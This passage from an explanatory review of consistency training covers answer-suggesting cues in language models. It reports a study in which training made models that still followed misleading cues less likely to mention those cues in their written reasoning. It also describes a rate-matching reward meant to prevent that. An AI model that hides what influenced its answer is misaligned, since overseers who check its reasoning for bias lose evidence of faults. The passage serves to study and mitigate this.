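One could instead write templates that suggest each answer option equally often. On a four-option question, a model that always follows the suggestion would then split its votes evenly, and F²C would skip the question. A model that follows it only sometimes would give its preferred answer most often, which could produce a majority for that answer. None of these studies tested this approach, which would work only for biases that someone had thought to vary.

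### When the model stops mentioning the cue

Consistency training can also make a remaining fault harder to notice. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, used BCT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, which reason in writing before they answer. The training prompts contained an argument for a wrong option. After training, both models followed such arguments less often, but when a misleading cue still changed their answer, they were less likely to mention it in their reasoning.

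This happens because BCT copies a whole response to a prompt that had no cue. Such a response never mentions the cue, so training discourages the model from mentioning it, whether or not the cue affects the answer. Someone checking the reasoning for bias would then find less evidence of it.

Imran and colleagues propose matching only how often the model follows the cue. Let p be the share of attempts that choose the suggested option when the cue is present, and p₀ the share that choose it without the cue. An attempt earns the reward

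r = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if the attempt chooses the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 0.40 and p₀ = 0.05, an attempt that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero.

This method reduced cue-following on kinds of cue not used in training as much as BCT did for Llama, and more than BCT did for GPT-OSS. The models mostly kept mentioning the cues that influenced them, though GPT-OSS mentioned the trained kind less often. The method takes a lot of computation, because each training question needs 128 attempts with the cue and 128 without it. Majority-vote rewards for mathematics problems likewise depend only on the final answer, so they should put less pressure on the written reasoning than training that copies whole responses.
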